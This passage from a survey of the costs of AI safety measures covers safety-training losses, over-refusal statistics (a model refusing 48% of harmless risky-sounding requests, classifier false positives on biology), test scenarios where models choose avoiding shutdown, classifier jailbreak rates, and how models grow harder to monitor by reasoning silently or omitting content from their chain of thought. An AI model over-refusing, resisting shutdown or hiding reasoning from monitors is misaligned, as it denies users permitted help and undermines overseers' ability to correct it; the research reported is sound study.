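| Choosing helpful, honest and harmless replies | 88.8 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Coping with misleading wording | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| Average | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |

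Projection reduced the average tax from 5.1 points to 1.9, while the average score on four safety tests fell only slightly, from 88.4 to 87.8. It removed nearly all of the loss on following instructions, but general knowledge scores fell further than without projection.

The paper's headline figure is instead an "average gain", the mean of the *relative* changes on the six tests above and the four safety tests. It rises from 34.0% with ordinary training to 42.7% with projection. On the short factual questions, the relative loss was 84% with ordinary training and 9% with projection. This difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 percentage points of improvement, although the model never answered more than about one in thirty of those questions correctly. The paper advises reading the average alongside the separate scores, and absolute changes in points are the better measure here.

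Projection also lengthened safety training by 61% in a single-stage test, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Training with general data mixed in, the remedy closest to InstructGPT's, took 4 hours 5 minutes. Projection therefore reduces the performance tax, which recurs whenever anyone uses the model, but adds a one-time development tax.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the rule in an important way. For a small step of size η, they showed that the loss of reasoning performance caused by the safety gradient $g_s$ is approximately

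$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

where $g_r$ is the reasoning gradient and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction. The loss is therefore positive only when the gradients conflict. When they agree, the safety step improves reasoning too, and subtracting the overlap would throw that improvement away. Sun and colleagues subtract it only when there is a conflict. The guarantee covers only the approximation, and small errors can still add up over many steps.

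The safety training also used reinforcement learning and problems in mathematics, coding and other kinds of reasoning. The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the score on the one general test reported fell from 86.6 to 85.3. These results show no sign that the loss grows with model size, though they cover only four models, and the largest took a different set of tests.

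Averages can hide larger losses on individual tests, however. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on one of the two coding tests, although its average fell by only 0.7. Its safety scores match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless requests that look risky, up from 5% before training. Adding examples of such requests to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 22% but also made the model somewhat less safe. None of the five ability tests would have detected these refusals, because tasks such as mathematics problems don't look risky.

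### Safety data in pretraining

All of these remedies limit the damage that safety training does to a finished model. *Alignment Pretraining* tries to shape a model's behavior earlier, during pretraining. The study trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens of text each. For one version, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well.

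Each model then had to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions that no document had been written to match, the rates were 40% and 6%. Both models then went through the same ordinary post-training. Afterwards, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates on the first set of questions were 34% and 9%.

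On seven tests of ability, the ordinary model averaged 49%. The version that saw the documents throughout pretraining averaged 45%, and two versions that saw them only near the end averaged 47%. The version that saw them throughout lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests but none on following instructions. With documents only near the end, the loss on general knowledge was six points.

The reference model in this comparison had already had ordinary safety training, so the loss of two to four points is in addition to any loss from that training. The estimate is also rough, because each version took about 20,000 processor-hours to train and the researchers could train each only once, so they don't know how much the scores vary between identical runs. The original mix of pretraining text had also been tuned to do well on several of these tests, so almost any addition might have lowered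 the scores a little.

### Refusals and thinner answers

Benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge rarely set off a model's safety behaviour. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, used harmless questions that sound risky, such as how to kill a frozen computer program (an invented example). Their baseline was the same model with its refusal behaviour removed. An AI judge read both answers and picked the more helpful one, and the "Safety Cost" is the share of comparisons that the baseline won:

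$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{baseline preferred to safety-trained model} \mid \text{language } L)$$

Yoon and colleagues tested four open models with between 27 billion and 72 billion parameters on 1,800 prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In most cases, safety training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. It also improved safety less in many of those languages, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. Safety improved nearly as much in Chinese as in English, but most of the models still lost more helpfulness in Chinese.

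One of the models, Qwen3-32B, had a low alignment tax in some languages because its safety training had little effect there. Users got fuller answers to harmless questions but less protection from harmful ones, so measuring only the tax would have made the training look successful.

Refusals explain only part of the loss in helpfulness. On the hardest set of prompts, languages with more refusals also had larger losses. On the other two sets, the difference in refusals was usually close to zero, but the gap in helpfulness remained. When both models answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more usable information or covered more of the topic, differences that a count of refusals would miss.

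The Safety Cost measures how often the baseline gave the better answer, but not how much better it was. If the judge has to pick a winner, a Safety Cost of 50% means no loss, because two equally helpful models would each win half the time. Differences between languages are easier to interpret than the Safety Cost itself, but with 300 prompts per language, a gap of about four percentage points could be due to chance.

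The comparison also can't detect knowledge lost during safety training, because the baseline is made from the safety-trained model. If safety training caused the model to forget some chemistry, the baseline lacks that chemistry too. Benchmarks run before and after safety training can detect forgetting but mostly miss unnecessary caution. A complete measurement would need both methods, and nobody has a common unit for adding their results together.

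### Young's geometric theory

Every tax discussed so far in this section was measured after training. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) tries to derive the tax from the structure of the model, in the hope that developers could predict it before they train.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and that each capability does too. Let $v$ be the safety direction and $c$ a capability direction, both of length one, with an angle α between them. Safety training shifts the representation by some amount δ. The shift can't be longer than a budget B, because developers penalise large departures from the original model. Then:

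- the safety gain is $\Delta_S = \langle v, \delta\rangle$, the distance moved along the safety direction
- the capability change is $\Delta_C = \langle c, \delta\rangle$, the distance moved along the capability direction
- the tax rate is $\tau = \lVert P_C v\rVert^2$, the squared length of the shadow that the safety direction casts on the space spanned by all the capability directions.

With a single capability, the rate is simply cos²α. Young proves that the largest possible safety gain for a given change in capability is

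$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

No shift within the budget can do better than this frontier. If capability must not change, then $\Delta_C = 0$ and the safety gain is $B \sin \alpha = B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. Young calls this tax-free safety.

If the angle is 60°, the cosine is 0.5 and the rate is 0.25. The safety gain with capability held fixed is then $B\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87B. A developer who could have gained 100 units of safety by ignoring capability gets 87 by holding it fixed, so a rate of 0.25 means giving up 13% of the safety gain. It doesn't mean that the model loses a quarter of its ability or 25 points on a test, and the theory has no rule for converting distances in the representation into test scores or computation.

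Small overlaps between safety and individual capabilities can add up. If four capabilities are at right angles to one another and each has a rate of 0.25, the combined rate is 1, and safety cannot improve without a loss in at least one of them. If the capabilities overlap with one another, the combined rate can be less than the sum.

### The missing sign

A square is never negative, so the tax rate can't distinguish safety training that harms a capability from safety training that helps it. The last column here shows what happens to capability if the developer spends the whole budget on safety, which changes capability by B cos α:

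| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability fixed | Capability change at full safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +B |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87B | +0.5B |
| 90° | 0 | B | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87B | −0.5B |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −B |

At 60°, the developer can have the full safety gain and a more capable model. The calculation puts the safety gain without capability loss at only 0.87B because it excludes any change in capability, including an improvement. At 120° the rate is the same, but safety gains above 0.87B reduce capability. The developer can gain 0.87B of safety with no capability loss, 0.96B with a loss of 0.25B, or the full B with a loss of 0.5B.

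The confusion is worst when the rate is 1. Young writes that any safety gain then requires a loss of capability, and describes the 0° case as an unavoidable trade-off. The trade-off is unavoidable at 180°, but at 0° safety and capability are the same direction and the frontier reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so they rise together. Young also has a result on negative taxes, in which improving a capability makes the model safer. The theory can therefore describe a benefit, but only by using the sign of the inner product, which the tax rate does not include.

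The fix is to let capability rise but not fall. The gain available without losing capability is then all of B when the angle α is at most 90°, and B sin α when it is larger. Sun and colleagues apply this rule by subtracting only conflicting gradients. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* subtracts every overlap, which corresponds to holding capability fixed, so it forgoes some of the gain in both safety and capability where the two agree.

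### Which predictions remain untested

Young reports no experiments. He shows that the geometry is consistent with several earlier findings, but says these matches aren't evidence, because many other theories would fit the findings equally well. One of the matches is also doubtful. Young cites Huang and colleagues as showing that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but they tested only mathematics and graduate-level science, so they had no other abilities to compare reasoning with.

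The most useful prediction is that researchers can tell which abilities will suffer by measuring the angles in a model before safety training. To test this, they would calculate the rates for a range of tasks, train the model, and check whether the tasks with the highest rates lose the most. Under Young's definition of the rate, some of those tasks could improve instead, so a fair test should use the signed cosine.

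Another prediction is that when two conflicting safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, pull a capability in opposite directions, holding that capability fixed should make it easier to achieve both. If two unrelated goals have inner products of 0.5 and −0.5 with a reasoning direction, holding reasoning fixed raises the cosine between the goals from 0 to 0.33. This follows from the algebra, but nobody has shown that real safety goals are arranged this way.

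The prediction about model size matters most for classifying overheads. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap a little by accident. Young splits the rate into two parts:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The part $\tau_0$ comes from real connections between safety and a capability, and doesn't shrink. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation. The part $R(d)$ comes from accidental overlaps. If these are random, it is about $m/d$ on average, where $m$ is the number of capabilities with no real connection to safety. With 100 such capabilities, it falls from about 0.024 at 4,096 dimensions to 0.006 at 16,384. If larger models gain unrelated capabilities in proportion to their dimensions, it doesn't fall at all.

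Young suggests measuring the rate for each task across a family of models to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. The nearest existing data are the 2021 results of Askell and colleagues, although these are test scores rather than angles and come from a prompt rather than safety training. The small loss on Lambada was about the same at every size, as one would expect from a permanent part. The loss on coding shrank as the models grew, as the theory allows, but became a gain in the two largest models.

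## Extra computation at run time: safety filters and readable reasoning

Safety training changes a model once, and researchers then infer any resulting loss of capability from test scores. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use extra computation for safety on every query. Some run filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Some also have the model write out its reasoning in enough detail for another program to check.

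### A filter's share of the computing bill

Anthropic's filter consists of two classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write many examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained two other language models on these examples to be the classifiers. One reads each request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and stops it if the estimate gets too high.

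The prototype's classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were guarding. They blocked too many harmless requests and used too much computation. The improved version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a longer list of permitted topics. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this increase from the cost per token on a random sample of real queries, assuming an efficient implementation. In automated tests, 86% of attempts to extract information about chemical weapons succeeded against the unguarded model, compared with 4.4% against the guarded one.

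A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, removed most of the extra computation. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to defeat but took 50% more computation. They then added a classifier that needed less computation to screen all the traffic and pass on only what looked suspicious. Finally, they replaced this screening classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes.

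| Filter | Computation (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the larger classifier uses one unit of computation per exchange, and a smaller classifier that screens every exchange uses a third of a unit and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the average is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that, which is why replacing it with a probe helped so much. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A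 separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the larger classifier that reads this traffic accounts for nearly all the remaining computation.

The table compares each filter with the first design rather than with the model. If the first design adds 23.7% to the model's computation, a filter that uses 3.5% as much as that design adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar figure, roughly 1% on the traffic of Claude Opus 4. The filter still multiplies computation by a constant factor, but that factor has fallen from about 1.24 to about 1.01.

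That 1% would be different for other models and users. If a model cost a fifth as much to run as Opus 4, the same classifier reading the same amount of text would add about 5%. Screening would also add more for scientists than for most users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If every exchange from a laboratory went to the larger classifier, screening would take about 18 times the average amount of computation and add about 18% to the cost of serving that laboratory.

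A filter that uses less computation is an improvement only if it protects as well as the old one. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, whereas at the first design's rate they would have found about four. A difference that small could be luck, so it seems fair to conclude that protection didn't get worse, but not that it became almost four times better.

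### Refusals that the ideal counterpart would share

Filters also make a system less helpful when they block requests that deserved an answer. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version of the successor system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the earlier classifiers.

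The real improvement is probably much smaller. The 0.38% is an increase over the model's own refusals, measured on conversations with a filter for chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new filter flagged, and its rules also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the first design themselves, it refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop is 32% when both are measured the same way. The two intermediate filters refused about 12 to 14 fewer queries per 100,000 than the final one.

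A developer can also set the refusal rate, within limits, by choosing how suspicious an exchange must be before the filter blocks it. The rate depends on the range of forbidden topics too. Sharma and colleagues got a false-positive rate of about 1.74% when they used the same improved method with the prototype's rules, which covered more kinds of weapon.

None of these percentages is the overhead, because the ideal counterpart would refuse some requests as well. This may seem odd for a system that wants the user's project to succeed, since someone making a nerve agent has a project too. But the filter serves the company that runs the assistant, and the company's project is to be useful to the public without helping anyone commit mass murder. A well-motivated person answering questions on the company's behalf would turn the poisoner away. The overhead is therefore only

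$$P(\text{the filter refuses and the ideal counterpart would have answered})$$

Anthropic's post presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. By that definition, refused harmless queries make up at most 0.05% of all queries. For example, if the filter refuses 500 of a million queries, and 200 of those came from people who wanted help with a weapon, at most 300 refusals are overhead, or 0.03% of all queries.

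Even 300 refusals may overstate the overhead. The counterpart has the same abilities as the real system, so it can't see who is typing either. If 100 of the innocent requests came from toxicologists whose questions looked exactly like a poisoner's, the counterpart might refuse those too, and the overhead would fall to 200 refusals, or 0.02%. The toxicologists would still be worse off because the system doesn't know who they are. Checking their credentials would help, but improving the system's motivation wouldn't.

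The 2025 figure has an error in the other direction. It counts only the increase in refusals, so it leaves out unnecessary refusals that the model was already making because of its safety training. The counterpart would have answered those requests, so they belong in the guarded system's total overhead, though not in the filter's share.

Averages over all traffic also hide which users get the most false positives. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and users of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic deployed in 2026, had the same problem with biology questions. When the model returned to worldwide use in July, Montti (2026) warned in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that its new classifier could produce false positives. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's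 biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve both medicine and weapons.

Anthropic had adjusted the classifiers to separate harmless questions from high-risk ones more accurately, so most of the blocks it removed were probably ones the counterpart wouldn't have made. The 85% reduction doesn't show how much overhead remains. If the classifiers had interrupted 10% of biology questions before the change, they would now interrupt 1.5%, but a virologist might notice little difference. IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists professional biology research and drug development among the requests that Anthropic still restricts, and describes the blocks as downgrades. If a blocked user still gets a worse answer, the overhead is the loss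 in quality, which a count of blocks can't measure.

### Reasoning that another program can check

Developers use monitors to catch misbehavior that filters miss. For example, a filter for weapons information won't detect an AI agent cheating on a programming task, because nothing in the agent's output is forbidden. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical monitor as a frontier AI agent that reviews another agent's actions and chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the monitored agent writes as it plans. A system's monitorability is how well people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

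A monitor can only use reasoning that is informative. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) judge how informative reasoning is by its legibility (whether a person can follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). They had a language model score the reasoning of several frontier models on difficult benchmarks, and the scores were high. They intended this as a check on models behaving normally, and said that developers also need tests with models that are trying to evade the monitor.

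OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitors directly, in 24 environments of three kinds:

- The researchers changed something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether this had influenced the model.
- The task had only a few possible solutions, which experts had listed, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model took.
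- The researchers could reliably measure something about the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task, and the monitor had to predict it.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI scored monitorability with the squared g-mean, which is normally the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

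### The monitorability tax

A developer can often reach the same capability with either a large model or a smaller one that writes out more reasoning. The large model does more work for each token, much of it in internal activations that the monitor can't read. OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of computation that varied by a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at various levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability at equal capability, using the average pass rate on three benchmarks as the measure of capability.

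In general, a smaller model at higher effort could do about as well as a larger model at low effort and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computation in total, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Because the two models are equally capable, comparing their computation gives the compute-equivalent overhead directly. If capability weren't held fixed, a weak model that wrote pages of clear reasoning but got the answer wrong might seem to provide monitorability with little extra computation.

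The next table gives an invented example in which the two models score equally well. It uses the approximation that a model needs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

| | Large model, short reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Operations to answer | 200 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Operations for a 10-billion-parameter monitor to read it all | 20 trillion | 300 trillion |
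| Total | 220 trillion | 600 trillion |

The small model needs 50% more computation than the large one to answer.
When the monitor's reading of both models' outputs is included, the overhead rises to 173%, because the small model produces fifteen times as much to read. The ideal counterpart would need no monitor, so compared with one that answers in 200 trillion operations, the overhead is 200%. The difference in money would be smaller, because a model can process many tokens at once when reading, which usually makes reading cheaper per operation than writing.

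OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for a loss of capability at equal computation. In the example, the small model can produce 10,000 tokens of reasoning with 200 trillion operations, instead of 15,000, and it might then score 68% where the large model scores 70%. This two-point tax and the 50% tax express the same trade-off in different units. On this second measure, OpenAI found a slight loss of capability for a large gain in monitorability. That is a good trade if it holds, but the size of the loss varies with the models and the level of effort, so developers can't apply a single multiple elsewhere.

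There are reasons to be cautious about this trade-off. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend in monitorability, possibly by chance. The capability tests covered only mathematics, science and coding, where long reasoning helps most. A smaller model probably also knows fewer facts, which longer reasoning can't supply, so two models that perform equally well on these tests might not do so on legal or historical questions. OpenAI also didn't count waiting time. If the small model in the example wrote five times as fast as the large one, its user would still wait three times as long.

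The most important limit is that the exchange works only when the large model isn't already running at full effort. At full effort, the strongest model will solve problems that no smaller model can solve with any amount of extra computation, so choosing the smaller model means losing the ability to solve them.

Monitoring can use more computation on some queries than on others. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its actions, with its original reasoning still in context, made it easier to monitor, especially after low-effort answers. A developer could ask these questions only when something looks suspicious. Anthropic's filter saves computation in the same way, and both approaches depend on the first check catching the cases that need a second.

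Some of the overhead of readable reasoning comes from training rather than run time. Penalising a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning could improve its behaviour, at least at first, but too much of this teaches the model to keep its intentions out of the text. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay informative may therefore have to forgo the improvement.

### When models need to write less

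In its 2025 study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not seriously reduce monitorability, though it had data from only two training runs. OpenAI has since released much of its test suite and added the results to the safety reports for models from o3 to GPT-5.4. It became more pessimistic in November 2026. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing anything down, and how far they can control what they write. Better text prediction and some changes of architecture made models better at solving problems without writing, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers concluded that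 models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

The AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from testing frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but a nearly sevenfold increase is hard to explain as estimation error.

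This could raise the overhead even if readable systems need no more computation than before, because the reference system would need less. Suppose the large model in the example learns to solve the same problem without writing out its reasoning, and produces only a 50-token answer. It now needs 10 trillion operations, while the small model still needs 300 trillion to reach the answer. The overhead, before any monitoring, rises from 50% to 2,900%. Christiano's imitation-trained driver fell behind in the same way.

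The effect should be weaker on long jobs, which no current model can do without writing out some of its reasoning. If a model had to write something down whenever it reached its limit, a job that takes a person eight hours would leave at least 80 written steps with a six-minute limit and 12 with a 40-minute one. Real work doesn't divide so evenly, but the monitor would still have some reasoning to read, with larger gaps between the steps.

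A developer could ask the model to fill in the gaps in its reasoning and pay for the extra tokens, but it is less clear how much this would reveal. The institute found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions. Tests may also miss some of the problem if models reason differently in situations that look like tests.

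The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. If the trend continues, a developer who insists on readable reasoning may have to keep using models that need to write down their reasoning, while competitors move on to models that don't. The monitorability tax would then grow with each generation of models, from a modest constant factor to a large one.

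## Models built to be interpretable: a large-factor training cost

If AI systems stop writing down much of their reasoning, people who want to know how a system reached an answer will have to look inside it. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight, and training sets billions of them. Anyone with the model can print out every weight, but the printout doesn't explain what the model does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that developers design the rules of training, "but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out the steps it follows.

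Most interpretability research studies models that are already trained. The alternative is to train a model to be readable, which rules out some arrangements of weights that training would otherwise use. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. A model of the same size with only a few connections per neuron will usually predict text less well, so matching the dense model's ability takes more computation. Nobody would need to read the equally capable, perfectly helpful system, so all of that extra computation is overhead.

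### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) quantified this overhead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

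These models were small. Most had eight layers, a width of 2,048 and a context window of only 256 tokens. The usual formula for this design (12 × layers × width²) gives about 400 million weights, of which only 400,000 would be nonzero at the sparsest setting. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could, by freezing them at their average activity, while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The remaining units form the circuit for that task, and its size is the number of nonzero weights that connect them. The interpretable model's circuits were about 16 times smaller (geometric mean) than those in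 a dense model that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the string. The researchers spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand.

Another circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The test confirmed this, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

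The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. That is a compute-equivalent overhead of 9,900% to 99,900%. A developer who could train a dense model for $1 million would need $100 million to $1 billion to train an interpretable model of comparable ability, and would pay a similar multiple to run it.

Sparse training seems to make the connections easier to understand, as well as fewer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

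### The autoencoder in GPT-4

A year earlier, OpenAI had expressed the penalty for readability as an amount of computation, using a different method, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train on a finished model's internal activity. It describes the activity at each moment as a combination of a few items from a very long list, then rebuilds the activity from that description. Researchers hope each item will correspond to a concept people recognise.

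Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with a list of 16 million items on a single layer of GPT-4. They then measured how much of GPT-4's ability the description captured:

1. They ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the real activity at that layer.
2. They measured the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token.
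3. They asked how much pretraining computation a language model would need to reach the same loss.

The answer was 10% of GPT-4's, which is a compute-equivalent overhead of 1/0.1 − 1, or 900%.

The older way of scoring autoencoders made the same result look almost perfect. It measured the share of the damage from setting the layer's activity to zero that the reconstruction avoided, and the GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2%. An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.1 with the reconstruction and 7.5 with zeros. The reconstruction avoids 5.4 of the 5.5 points of damage, which is 98.2%. But if a tenfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by only 0.1 at this level, a loss of 2.1 matches that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

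Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer of a model with one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit requires replacing several layers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but warned that the right curve for converting loss into computation is hard to find.

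These percentages don't mean quite the same thing as the factor for sparse models. Studying GPT-4 with an autoencoder doesn't make it worse, and its users would face the 900% only if the developer ran the model through the readable description. Otherwise, the figure measures how much the description leaves out, and the missing part could include whatever a safety researcher is looking for. In a weight-sparse model, the network that people read is the same one that users run.

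### Can the factor come down?

Part of the hundredfold to thousandfold increase in training compute comes from hardware. The fastest parts of an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered among them. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted on zeros. Chips also have general-purpose units that can skip the zeros, but on Nvidia's H100 these perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the block multipliers. On those figures, skipping should be faster whenever fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found it was faster only below about 1%.

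If 1% is the break-even point, a model that keeps only 0.1% of its weights might run roughly ten times faster this way. Training would speed up less, because about a third of its computation goes into working out how each weight should change, and that step multiplies two dense blocks of numbers however sparse the model is. Making the other two-thirds ten times faster would cut the total by 60%. A 1,000-fold overhead would then fall to about 100-fold for running the model and 400-fold for training it, which is still large.

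Gao and colleagues see other ways to improve efficiency, such as reviving the many neurons that stop responding during training. But they think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones, even on chips designed for them, because routing each weight separately takes up chip space that could hold more arithmetic circuits. They don't expect anyone to train an interpretable frontier model by this method.

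Their alternative is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", simple functions that translate the activity in each layer of one model into activity in the other. In a test with two four-layer models, they found the unit in the sparse model that registers the type of quotation mark, changed its value and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, worked less well.

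With bridges, users would still run the dense model, so the overhead moves from every query to a single training run. That run could also be fairly small if the sparse model covered only a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. Suppose the sparse model only has to match a dense model trained with 1/10,000 of the frontier model's computation. Even if sparsity multiplied that computation by 1,000, training the sparse model would add 10% to the frontier model's training computation, not counting the extra runs of the frontier model needed to fit the bridges. Nobody knows yet whether such a weak model could explain deception in a much stronger one, and two tests on punctuation provide little evidence either way.

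### Are ordinary networks readable already?

All of this spending is based on the assumption that dense networks are too tangled to read directly. Researchers came to believe this partly because they found individual neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

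In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish this view, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, and that about another 7% have two related functions. He had also once found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of an old image-recognition network. He retrained that network with the same size and training data, but added design improvements that engineers had since introduced to help networks learn. As a side effect, 99% to 100% of the layer became easy to interpret.

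The language-model figures are preliminary, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages also depend on how much weak activity one ignores and on what counts as one job. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer measurements from a related model in which most neurons belong to groups called experts. At each step, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

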